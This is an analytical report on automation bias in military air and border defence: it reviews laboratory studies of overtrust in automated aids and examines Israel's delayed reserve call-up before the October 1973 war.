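# Overtrust in automated defence systems: how commanders miss attacks and call for help too late

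## How automated defences work, and what it means to trust them too much

Automated defence systems are sensors and weapons that detect, classify or engage threats with little or no human action at each step. They include radars, camera fences along borders, remote-controlled guns, and interception systems that shoot down rockets, missiles, drones or aircraft. Armed forces rely on them because many attacks come too fast, or across too wide a front, for people to spot and stop unaided. When such a system fails, the people relying on it may see nothing wrong, fire at the wrong target, or call for help too late. Too much trust in the system can cause these errors, but so can a wrong belief about the enemy, a shortage of equipment, or poor design or training. These four causes can be hard for an outside observer to tell apart.

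Air defence became automated in stages. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer from the US Army's research laboratory, begins with gun crews who found aircraft by sight and sound and fired large numbers of shells at them. Radar lengthened the range, but each unit still fought largely alone. From the mid-1950s, because long-range bombers were a threat and guided missiles were expensive, commanders had to pick the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each target. Computers helped them choose. The American Missile Minder was an early decision-support system, software that analyses data and recommends an identification or action for a human to accept or reject. In the early 1980s the US Army's Patriot missile system built this kind of automation into the weapon itself. Its operators became supervisors who set the goals and monitored a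 computer as it did the moment-to-moment work.

### One threat, from echo to interceptor

A radar detects an aircraft flying towards a defended base by sending out radio pulses and picking up their echoes. An aircraft that flies low can stay hidden behind hills or the curve of the Earth until it is close, and a small drone returns an echo as faint as a bird's. Because a single echo gives little information, the computer joins successive echoes into a track with a speed, a height and a heading.

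Software also removes tracks from the display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a setting on Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air defence system, that deletes tracks matching preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. This keeps the screen readable, but whether the screen is empty depends partly on what someone earlier chose to hide.

Aegis and Patriot crews next identify each track by its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. A 1991 US Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned sailors that the IFF equipment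 might well be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look. If time ran short and no correct reply came, they were to assume the aircraft was hostile, which meant treating missing information as a sign of an enemy when they had the least time to check it.

In the last step, engagement, the system calculates where an interceptor can meet the target, launches the interceptor and guides it there. The time available depends heavily on the target's speed. A missile that covers 1.5 kilometres a second crosses 60 kilometres in forty seconds, while a drone flying at 50 metres a second takes twenty minutes to cover the same distance.

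### The three engagement modes

The engagement mode determines how much of this work a human does. In manual mode, the operator assesses each track, identifies it and orders the shot. In semi-automatic mode, the system identifies and ranks the threats, but nothing launches until a human approves. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its set parameters, and the human can only stop it. The comparison by Kahn and colleagues shows that identification has its own setting on both Aegis and Patriot. A crew can therefore control firing while the computer identifies targets, so an operator may approve a shot based on an identification that nobody has checked.

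If the operator does nothing, a missile launches in automatic mode but not in manual or semi-automatic mode. A distracted or hesitant operator therefore lets a mistaken shot go ahead in automatic mode and lets a real attacker through in the other two.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan drew up a ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level one the computer offers no help, and at level ten it acts without regard to the operator. At level five the computer acts only if the operator approves, and at level six it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time, so semi-automatic and automatic fire are only one level apart. Crews can also change levels during a battle. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic to engage a ballistic missile gives the computer control for that engagement, and somebody then has to judge when to take it back.

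Public debate often blurs these distinctions. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the directive's categories rest mainly on the operator's role, so an air defence battery can change category when its crew changes a setting. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the directive does not require a human "in the loop", although many people believe it does. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says one fault an update could fix is the habit of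 treating "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" as the same thing. For any particular shot, it is more useful to know whether a person had to approve it or could only stop it, what that person could see, and how many seconds remained.

### The human chain behind the machine

Interceptors and remote-controlled guns may not stop an attack, especially one that brings soldiers across a border or into a base. When they fail, people have to bring help, which takes six steps: notice, recognise, report, request help, decide and arrive.

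Noticing means perceiving a signal, such as a dot moving on a screen or a sound heard directly. Recognising means working out that the signal is an attack, what kind it is and how large. The engineer Mica Endsley makes the same distinction in her account of situational awareness, which Hawley and colleagues use. She separates perceiving what is there from comprehending what it means and projecting what it will do next.

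Once an attack is recognised, a report must reach someone who can act on it. The local commander must then conclude that the forces already there are not enough, and ask for more. A higher commander, who may have many other reports to deal with, decides whether to grant the request. Finally, the reinforcements have to arrive, which is possible only if they exist, are armed and awake, and have an open road.

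Detecting an attack, deciding to call for help and waiting for it to arrive must all happen before the defenders are overrun. Suppose a post can hold out for an hour and the nearest reserve is 45 minutes away by road. That leaves 15 minutes to notice the attack and call for help. If an officer waits ten minutes for the sensors to confirm what a sentry has already heard, only five remain.

Operators, commanders and automated systems that share a task form a human-machine team, and a single strike can cut several links between them. If a fence's cameras and a unit's radios depend on the same mast, destroying it disables both the cameras that would detect an attack and the radios that would report it. Headquarters then hears nothing and can't tell from the silence alone whether the unit is under attack or having a quiet night.

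### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning, more than the system's accuracy warrants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, stresses that users discount information that contradicts the system, and finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools.

Overtrust leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a guard hears an engine but does nothing because the display shows no alert. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when an operator approves a shot at a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled hostile. Late calls for help are mostly omission errors, because no single wrong output prompts them and the delay grows while nobody acts.

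Complacency means checking a system less often than its real failure rate calls for. A sensor that fails once in twenty nights needs more checking than one that fails once in ten thousand. An operator can distrust a radar and still stop watching it properly, because attention is hard to sustain. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even motivated people struggled to watch an uneventful display for more than about half an hour.

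Algorithm aversion is the opposite of overtrust: a person rejects a machine's advice even though it is right, or more reliable than their own judgement. Simply teaching crews to be suspicious can therefore replace overtrust with aversion. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable a system is in the current conditions, including jamming, bad weather, the number of targets and any new type of drone that the designers never tested against. Reliability can also differ between alarms and silence. If a sensor gives many false alarms but misses almost nothing, its alarms deserve little trust and its silence deserves a great deal.

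### When the organisation does the trusting

An operator's trust shows in decisions made within seconds at a screen, but organisations also trust automated systems. Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the technical design, and the organisation's training, procedures and policies. One of their examples comes from outside the military. The UK Post Office made an institutional commission error when it relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches, despite substantial evidence that the system was wrong.

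Institutional reliance means planning troop numbers, reserves and alert levels on the expectation that a system will work. For example, a force installs sensors along a border, finds that they perform well, and moves a battalion elsewhere. The move may be sensible, since freeing soldiers for other work is one reason to buy sensors. It becomes overtrust when planners assume the system is more reliable than it is, or have no backup for when it fails.

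Operators' trust in an automated system can differ from how much their institution relies on it. A guard may doubt every camera on the fence and still have nobody to call, because planners counted on those cameras two years earlier and moved troops elsewhere. Reversing that decision takes much longer than a guard's second look, since the battalion cannot return within the hour. Smaller forces also mean fewer patrols and sentries, whose reports could have shown that the sensors were wrong.

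### How a belief about the enemy and trust in a system compound

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a belief when a signal arrives. It is easiest to follow in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if an attack is coming ÷ chance of the signal if none is)

The numbers below are illustrative. The example also assumes that the two signals are conditionally independent, meaning that if someone already knew whether an attack was coming, seeing one signal would not help them predict the other.

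Suppose two commanders receive the same warning, which is 20 times more likely if an attack is coming than if one is not. The first believes the enemy would not dare to attack, and initially puts the probability at 1 in 1,000. The warning raises his odds from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. The second initially puts the probability at 5%, so his odds rise from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of about 51%.

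Now the sensors stay silent, as they do in 99% of cases without an attack. How much this should reassure a commander depends on how often they would also stay silent during an attack. If the second commander thinks the sensors miss 5% of attacks, he multiplies his odds of an attack by 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or roughly one-twentieth, and his estimate falls to about 5%, where it was before the warning. If he allows that the enemy may blind the sensors and that they miss half of all attacks, he multiplies by 0.50 ÷ 0.99, or roughly one-half, and his estimate is still about 35%.

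| Commander | At the start | After the warning | After silence, if sensors miss 5% of attacks | After silence, if sensors miss half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the enemy would not dare | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Thinks an attack is possible | 5% | 51% | 5% | 35% |

The effects of the two judgements on the odds of attack multiply. The commanders' starting beliefs put their odds a factor of about 53 apart, and the two views of the sensors contribute another factor of ten, so the lowest and highest figures in the last two columns differ more than five-hundredfold in odds, on identical evidence. If each man calls for reinforcements once he puts the chance of attack above 10%, only the second will call, and only if he doubts the sensors.

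In practice, a commander's two figures are linked. One who thinks the enemy weak will probably also think the enemy unable to blind a radar, so his low starting belief raises his trust in the silence. Signals are also seldom fully independent, because an enemy planning a surprise has reason to suppress the sensors and the other warning signs together. And a miss rate measured in trials may be a poor guide to how often the fence will miss an opponent who has spent a year studying it.

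### A test for overtrust

One can test whether overtrust mattered in a given case by asking whether the outcome would have been different if the people involved had known how often the system fails in those conditions. Everything else stays the same, including their equipment, their training and what they believed about the enemy. They still would not know that the system would fail that day.

Suppose the sensors in the example miss half of all attacks. If the second commander had known this, he would have put the chance of an attack at 35% instead of 5% and called for help, so overtrust explains his failure. The first commander's estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1% and he would still have done nothing, so his failure is explained by what he believed about the enemy. A commander who knows he has too few interceptors, asks for more and gets none has a shortage that better knowledge of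 their reliability would not have fixed.

A "yes" needs another check, because people can be ignorant of a system without trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues recount how Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 Max and told pilots too little about it, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Better knowledge might have prevented the crashes, but pilots can hardly overtrust software they have barely heard of, so the failure was one of design and training. The answer can also depend on who we imagine knowing more. A crew that learned the truth on the night of an attack might have had no reserve within reach, while the staff officers who sent the reserve away could have acted on the same fact two years earlier.

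## What experiments on automation bias have measured

In laboratory experiments on automation bias, researchers put two groups through the same events, one with an automated aid and one without. A real attack doesn't allow this comparison, because nobody can repeat it without the automated system to see whether the guards would have noticed more. The early experiments used students and simulated cockpits. More recent ones use a military task, telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and one of them tested future US Army officers.

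### Simulated flights with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, in 1999. It used 80 student volunteers. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) said the results should alarm cockpit designers. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

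Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or whenever a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge stayed red for ten seconds and then returned to normal, so a student who looked away for too long missed the event.

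The eight flights contained 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced events on the screen and displayed the action to take. The aid failed on twelve events. It announced nothing on six, and on the other six it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

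| Events | Average handled correctly without the aid | Average handled correctly with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid worked | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy at 65%, but the averages work out at 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

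Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. Judging from the averages, the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when it worked and lowered it by about 52 points when it failed. At those rates, an aid improves the total score if it fails on fewer than about one event in five, and this one failed on 12 in 100. The unaided students responded correctly to nearly all of the twelve failure events but only 82% of the others, so the twelve were probably easier to spot than most, and a failure might reduce accuracy less on harder events.

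This arithmetic also gives every event equal weight. That may suit a test with gauges, but an air defence crew that correctly handles a thousand harmless tracks and misses one attack has performed badly.

The students who used the aid underestimated its accuracy but still relied on it too much. It announced 94% of events and its instructions were right 94% of the time, but they put these figures at about 81% and 82%. Their opinions did matter somewhat. Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more. If the students had known the true failure rate, they might well have checked less. Investigators who look for overtrust only in operators' beliefs about a system will therefore miss some of it.

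Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, using 144 students, 48 of them working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. The pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

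One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share a task. The multiplication problems may also have kept the second student too busy to watch properly, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a commander can't assume that two people watching the same display will catch twice as many of its failures. Explicitly warning students about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no measurable effect on omission errors.

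### Why people check a dependable aid less often

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias both stem from how people direct their attention. Complacency appears mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Some operators never look at the raw information, and others look at it without taking it in because the aid has already given them an answer. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone did not cure complacency.

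Mary Cummings had applied similar reasoning to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that people tend not to look for evidence against a solution once a computer has offered it, and that a shortage of time makes this worse. She advised against high levels of automation where events change quickly and the aid cannot be perfectly reliable. Air defence fits that description, although lack of time is also the main reason for automating it.

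People made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). On the attention account, this is because a student who checks a gauge has to look away from the moving target, and after a hundred checks that find nothing wrong, another seems a waste of effort. An aid that sometimes performs badly gives its users regular reasons to check. With a constantly accurate one, the operator also gets little practice at recognising a failure.

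A dependable aid can be the better choice even if its operators become complacent. Suppose two aids each handle 1,000 events. The more reliable one fails on 10, and its complacent operators catch only 4 of the failures, so 6 get through. The other fails on 100, and its watchful operators catch 80, so 20 get through. The more reliable aid lets fewer errors through, even though its operators miss 60% of its failures and the other operators miss only 20%. This comparison assumes that failures arrive at their usual rate. An enemy who can blind the more reliable aid can make it fail when he chooses, and its operators would then miss 60% of the failures he causes.

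Kahn and colleagues take the review to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison they quote doesn't quite establish this, because it is between accuracy that stayed high and accuracy that varied. The variation itself might have kept people alert, whatever the average accuracy.

Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow it. Mosier and colleagues, by contrast, found in 1998 that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Both results are consistent with the idea that novices defer because they doubt themselves, while experts stop checking because the system has worked well for years.

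### Nine thousand people tell friend from enemy

Most of this evidence came from cockpits and clinics, and much of it predates modern AI. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) still described research on AI-driven workplaces as limited. Horowitz and Kahn tried to fill part of the gap in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024). They used a military task and surveyed a much larger sample of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

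Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. They then did ten test rounds, with ten or seven seconds to answer and some features partly or completely hidden.

After most answers, participants received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser either had received "extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

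Horowitz and Kahn measured people's AI background with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with almost no background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and those who know it well use it with better judgment.

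These percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve shows how readily people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so. Horowitz and Kahn also measured how often people changed their answers in the right direction. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, this figure rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. That is better evidence that knowledge helps, although it applies to only part of the sample.

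The fall to 16% at the right-hand end of the curve is also a statistical model's prediction for a level of background that hardly anyone in the survey had. The average score on the background index was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI completely correctly.

The task was also difficult for participants, who got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to take advice, especially from an adviser with supposedly extensive training, so deferring isn't necessarily a bias. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

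### West Point cadets compared with the public

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed members of the general public partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do such a task differently. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption by giving the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under.

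Their main analysis uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

| Measure | Rounds counted | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice: 1,592 for the public, 516 for cadets | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice: 870 for both groups together | 18.2% | 8.3% |
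| "Algorithm aversion" | All easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows give rates for the same mistake with different denominators. The first row includes rounds in which the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The second excludes those rounds and also adjusts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Because the advice was wrong about half the time, changing the denominator alone would roughly double the first row's figures. Doubling them gives 18.0% and 7.8%, very close to the adjusted estimates of 18.2% and 8.3%, so nearly all of the increase comes from the denominator. The adjusted estimates are the better measure of how often people follow bad advice when they receive it.

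By either measure, cadets made the mistake less than half as often as the public. The 95% confidence intervals for the adjusted estimates are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, so they do not overlap. However, the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes and could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

The third row has a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues define algorithm aversion here as rejecting correct AI advice, and count 718 cases among the public and 229 among the cadets. The advice was right in about half the rounds, so cadets must have received correct advice about 258 times. If all 229 cases were real rejections, cadets turned down correct advice almost 90% of the time.

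That is hardly possible, because cadets could reject correct advice only when their first answer was wrong. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier test rounds, correct advice contradicted their first answer only about 60 times. Even if they had guessed every time, the figure would have been only about 129. The same reasoning rules out 718 rejections by the public, who received correct advice about 796 times and got 52% of their practice rounds right.

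The most likely explanation is that the count includes people who agreed with the correct advice from the start and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues do not say this, though they acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of a system from confidence in one's own first answer. If this explanation is right, the near-identical figures of 45.1% and 44.4% don't show that cadets and the public are equally averse to algorithms, or support the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. Recounting only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted the first answer would show whether it is right.

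This problem does not affect the finding that cadets showed less automation bias, but the reason for their lower rate is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI helped, though they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher on AI background (0.41 against 0.25) and were less inclined to think AI more accurate than people. Yet in the adjusted analysis, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else about the cadets may have mattered, such as how West Point selects them or how seriously they took a task that resembled their future work.

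Skill could also explain why the cadets gave up fewer right answers than the public. They were much better at recognising the aircraft, and someone who knows the answer has less reason to change it. Practice scores did not predict this mistake in the adjusted analysis either, but five rounds give only a rough measure of ability. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right, so the cadets' skill also gave them more opportunities to make this mistake, but they still gave up fewer right answers.

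The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had become widely available. Kahn and colleagues argue that this difference matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. But Horowitz and Kahn had found that familiarity with AI changes how people respond to its advice, and Kahn and colleagues attribute some of the cadets' greater AI background to the later date. The comparison group also came from nine countries, while the cadets were all at one American academy. A group of American students tested in the same month would have made a better comparison.

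Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs about equally often in the two cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but in this experiment the advice was wrong about half the time under either description. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that they had no chance to check against the adviser's performance. An officer who receives a new radar with a very favourable test report is in much the same position.

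### How far the results carry over to war

The cadet experiment could not measure omission errors, in which people miss a problem because an aid raises no alarm. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Omission errors are the most likely to delay a call for help, and the evidence on them described above comes mainly from Skitka's experiments with students in the 1990s. A cadet who rejects a wrong label on a picture may still fail to check for an attack when the screen stays empty, because checking requires sustained attention rather than a judgement about a label.

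Cadets are also not commanders and have little operational experience, but the result for experienced pilots is a reason not to assume that senior officers would do better. Paul Lushenko studied the US military more directly in *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), a conjoint experiment with US officers. Respondents in such experiments judge hypothetical options whose features vary at random, which shows how much weight they give to each feature. Kahn and colleagues describe his work and an earlier study of cadets as evidence that military respondents trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Such views could shape what officers buy and which rules they write. They are weaker evidence of what the same officers would do with a wrong identification and seven seconds to decide, because Skitka's students also expressed doubts about their aid and followed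 it anyway.

The laboratory setting probably makes some errors look rarer than they would be at a guard post. Skitka's students had 100 events in a little over an hour, while a sentry may watch a quiet border for months. The students could check the aid by looking elsewhere on the same screen, but a border unit may have to send out a patrol. Other differences make errors look more common than they would be in the field. Nobody in the experiments risked death if they were wrong, and Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. A real attack can also produce explosions and gunfire that people notice without any sensor.

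Participants in these experiments had no reason to think an enemy was weak or deterred. This helps isolate the effect of the machine. Skitka's two groups faced identical events, so the aid itself must have caused the extra omissions. For the same reason, however, the results cannot show how much more a commander would rely on a silent sensor if he already believed no attack was coming. The aids also failed on a schedule set by the experimenters, and no opponent was studying them to learn when people had stopped checking.

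These experiments all concern the first two steps in getting help, noticing a signal and recognising what it means. None of the participants had to report an attack to a superior, ask for troops or decide whether to release a reserve. Skitka's pairs come closest to a military team, but they sat together and neither outranked the other. A lieutenant who doubts a sensor may still have to persuade a colonel whose plans depend on it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments with whole teams could test how far such errors come from an organisation's procedures rather than an operator's own bias.

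## October 1973: Israel's warning system and the delayed call-up of reserves

On the afternoon of 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on two fronts while most of Israel's soldiers were still at home. Israel's leaders had watched both armies gather for more than a week without calling up the reserves. Most of them thought the enemy was too weak to attack, and the laboratory experiments did not include a prior belief of this kind. Israel's warning system also relied on people rather than automation. They chose when to listen to the enemy, interpreted what they heard and reported it to their superiors. The case therefore tests whether this kind of failure requires automation.

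### What "the conception" held

Israeli military intelligence worked from a theory that Israelis came to call "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise attack, the theory had two parts: Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

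Good evidence supported the first part. In the war of June 1967, Israeli pilots destroyed 304 Egyptian aircraft on the ground, and Egypt lost the Sinai peninsula within days. George Gawrych's US Army study, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, adds that Israeli aircraft bombed Egypt's heartland in January 1970 and that the Soviet Union later refused to supply Egypt with its more advanced planes. Egypt's commanders reasoned much as the Israelis supposed. In January 1972 the war minister, Muhammad Sadiq, told President Anwar Sadat that Egypt should wait until it could win a decisive battle, and stressed that its air force could not yet challenge Israel's.

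Sadat dismissed Sadiq in October 1972 and prepared for a smaller war. He thought that seizing a strip of land on the east bank of the Suez Canal would be enough to break the diplomatic stalemate. His army could do this without controlling the sky, because anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side of the canal covered about 20 kilometres of Sinai and the planned bridgeheads were only 12 to 15 kilometres deep. Infantry with portable anti-tank missiles would fight the Israeli tanks. Israeli intelligence's theory had described Egyptian military thinking fairly well until Sadat changed the plan, but analysts kept using it for another year.

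Israeli analysts correctly assumed that Syria would not attack without Egypt. But because they had wrongly ruled out an Egyptian attack, they also dismissed the threat from Syria, and could explain away almost anything the Syrian army did.

### A defence that depended on 48 hours' warning

Israel kept a small standing army and relied on reservists for about two-thirds of its battlefield strength, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*. The standing army had to hold until the reservists arrived.

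Israel's defences in Sinai included the Bar-Lev Line, a chain of small forts built along the Suez Canal in 1968–69. By 1973 the army had closed some, leaving about 22. The canal was around 200 metres wide, and Israeli engineers had raised a sand rampart 20 to 25 metres high on their bank. Israeli planners thought the Egyptians would need at least 24 hours, and perhaps 48, to break through and establish a sizeable bridgehead. But Egyptian engineers had found that high-pressure water pumps could wash a gap in the rampart in two hours.

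Gawrych describes two plans for defending Sinai. Under Dovecote, the regular forces there, about 18,000 troops with 300 tanks and 70 guns, would defeat a limited crossing at the water's edge. Under Rock, two reserve armoured divisions would join them in a major war. Both plans assumed that military intelligence would give nearly 48 hours' warning, during which the reserves would mobilise and the air force would attack the Egyptian and Syrian missile batteries. A late warning would therefore weaken both the army and the air force, yet planners also counted on the air force to make up for the small ground force. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) quotes the air force general Mordechai Hod as saying that aircraft could cover for the shortage of tanks in Sinai and hold off any beachhead for 24 hours.

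Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had promised the army warning of an attack. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. It also found that the army relied totally on the promise and had no detailed plan for the regular forces to stop a full attack on both fronts by themselves. Geography made the promise harder to keep. The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) argues that Israel lost advance warning by occupying the east bank of the Suez Canal, and that its leaders failed to recognise this. The Egyptian army no longer had to advance across Sinai and could prepare an attack from its own side of the canal, where it regularly held exercises.

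### The special means of collection

Much of the leaders' confidence in the promise came from covert listening devices on the Egyptian side of the canal, which officials called the "special means of collection" or Israel's "insurance policy". Their exact nature is still secret. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* cites the journalist Howard Blum, who wrote that the devices were attached to buried telephone and cable lines outside Cairo. Operators switched them on with a signal and could then hear both calls and conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. The devices ran on batteries, and Israel would have had to send commandos into Egypt to replace them. Using the devices also increased the risk that the Egyptians would find them.

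The devices had worked well in May 1973, when Egypt held a large exercise and Israel prepared for war. The conversations they intercepted indicated that it was only an exercise. Senior officials concluded that the devices could give at least 48 hours' warning of a real attack. But a correct report that no attack is coming doesn't show how often a sensor would miss one. That summer the Egyptians apparently found some other Israeli equipment, and from June operators switched the devices on only intermittently. Only Zeira could authorise their full use.

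In the first days of October, Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, refused to turn on the "special devices" in Egypt. Menachem Digli, who headed the intelligence corps' collection department, testified that he had asked for them to be turned on two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. Zeira's superiors thought the devices were already on. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, told the commission that investigated the war that he had been absolutely certain of it. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, said he had learned only after the war that they were off. He reportedly told a colleague that he had twice asked Zeira whether all the sources were in use and that Zeira had said yes.

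The historian Uri Bar-Joseph's *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) calls the confusion over whether the devices were working the "missing link" between Israel's extensive information and its failure to mobilise in time. In his view, Zeira knew that his superiors were mistaken and deliberately did not correct them.

In reply, Zeira told the commission that his criterion for using the devices was "a situation of uncertainty", and that for most of the week he had no doubt the Egyptians were exercising. He said he did not consult Elazar because the decision was his own to make. Forty years later he told Israel Hayom that he had a document written by the operator showing that the devices were on for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday 5 October, and that the operator had heard nothing of value. Yossi Langotsky, who had commanded the unit in charge of the devices,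 said this was only a technical check and that Zeira had ordered it finished by 6 a.m.

That Friday morning, Dayan asked whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines, and Zeira answered, "Totally quiet." Operators may still have been listening at that point if Zeira's timing is right, but had stopped at least three hours earlier if Langotsky's is. Either way, Dayan assumed the answer was based on a full week of listening. A device that is off stays silent whether or not an attack is coming, so its silence on the earlier days should not have reassured him at all.

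It is less clear that switching the devices on sooner would have helped. The historian Yigal Kipnis accepts that they were in real use on Thursday night, but argues that the Egyptians, who knew Israel was listening, sent the order to attack in envelopes delivered by hand. Noam Shapira, an intelligence officer who worked on Egyptian signals, thought the devices would have added nothing important to what Israel already knew. But Uri Naaman, then a lieutenant in military intelligence, remembered that when the devices went into full use, hours before the war, they confirmed that the Egyptians were preparing to attack. Zeira testified that they gave no sign of this until the war began. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the intercepts.

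### The signs that looked like an exercise

Israel had plenty of other evidence. After its pilots shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on 13 September, its leaders expected some form of retaliation, so they had a ready explanation when Syrian troops moved forward. By 30 September nearly the whole Syrian army was in position to attack.

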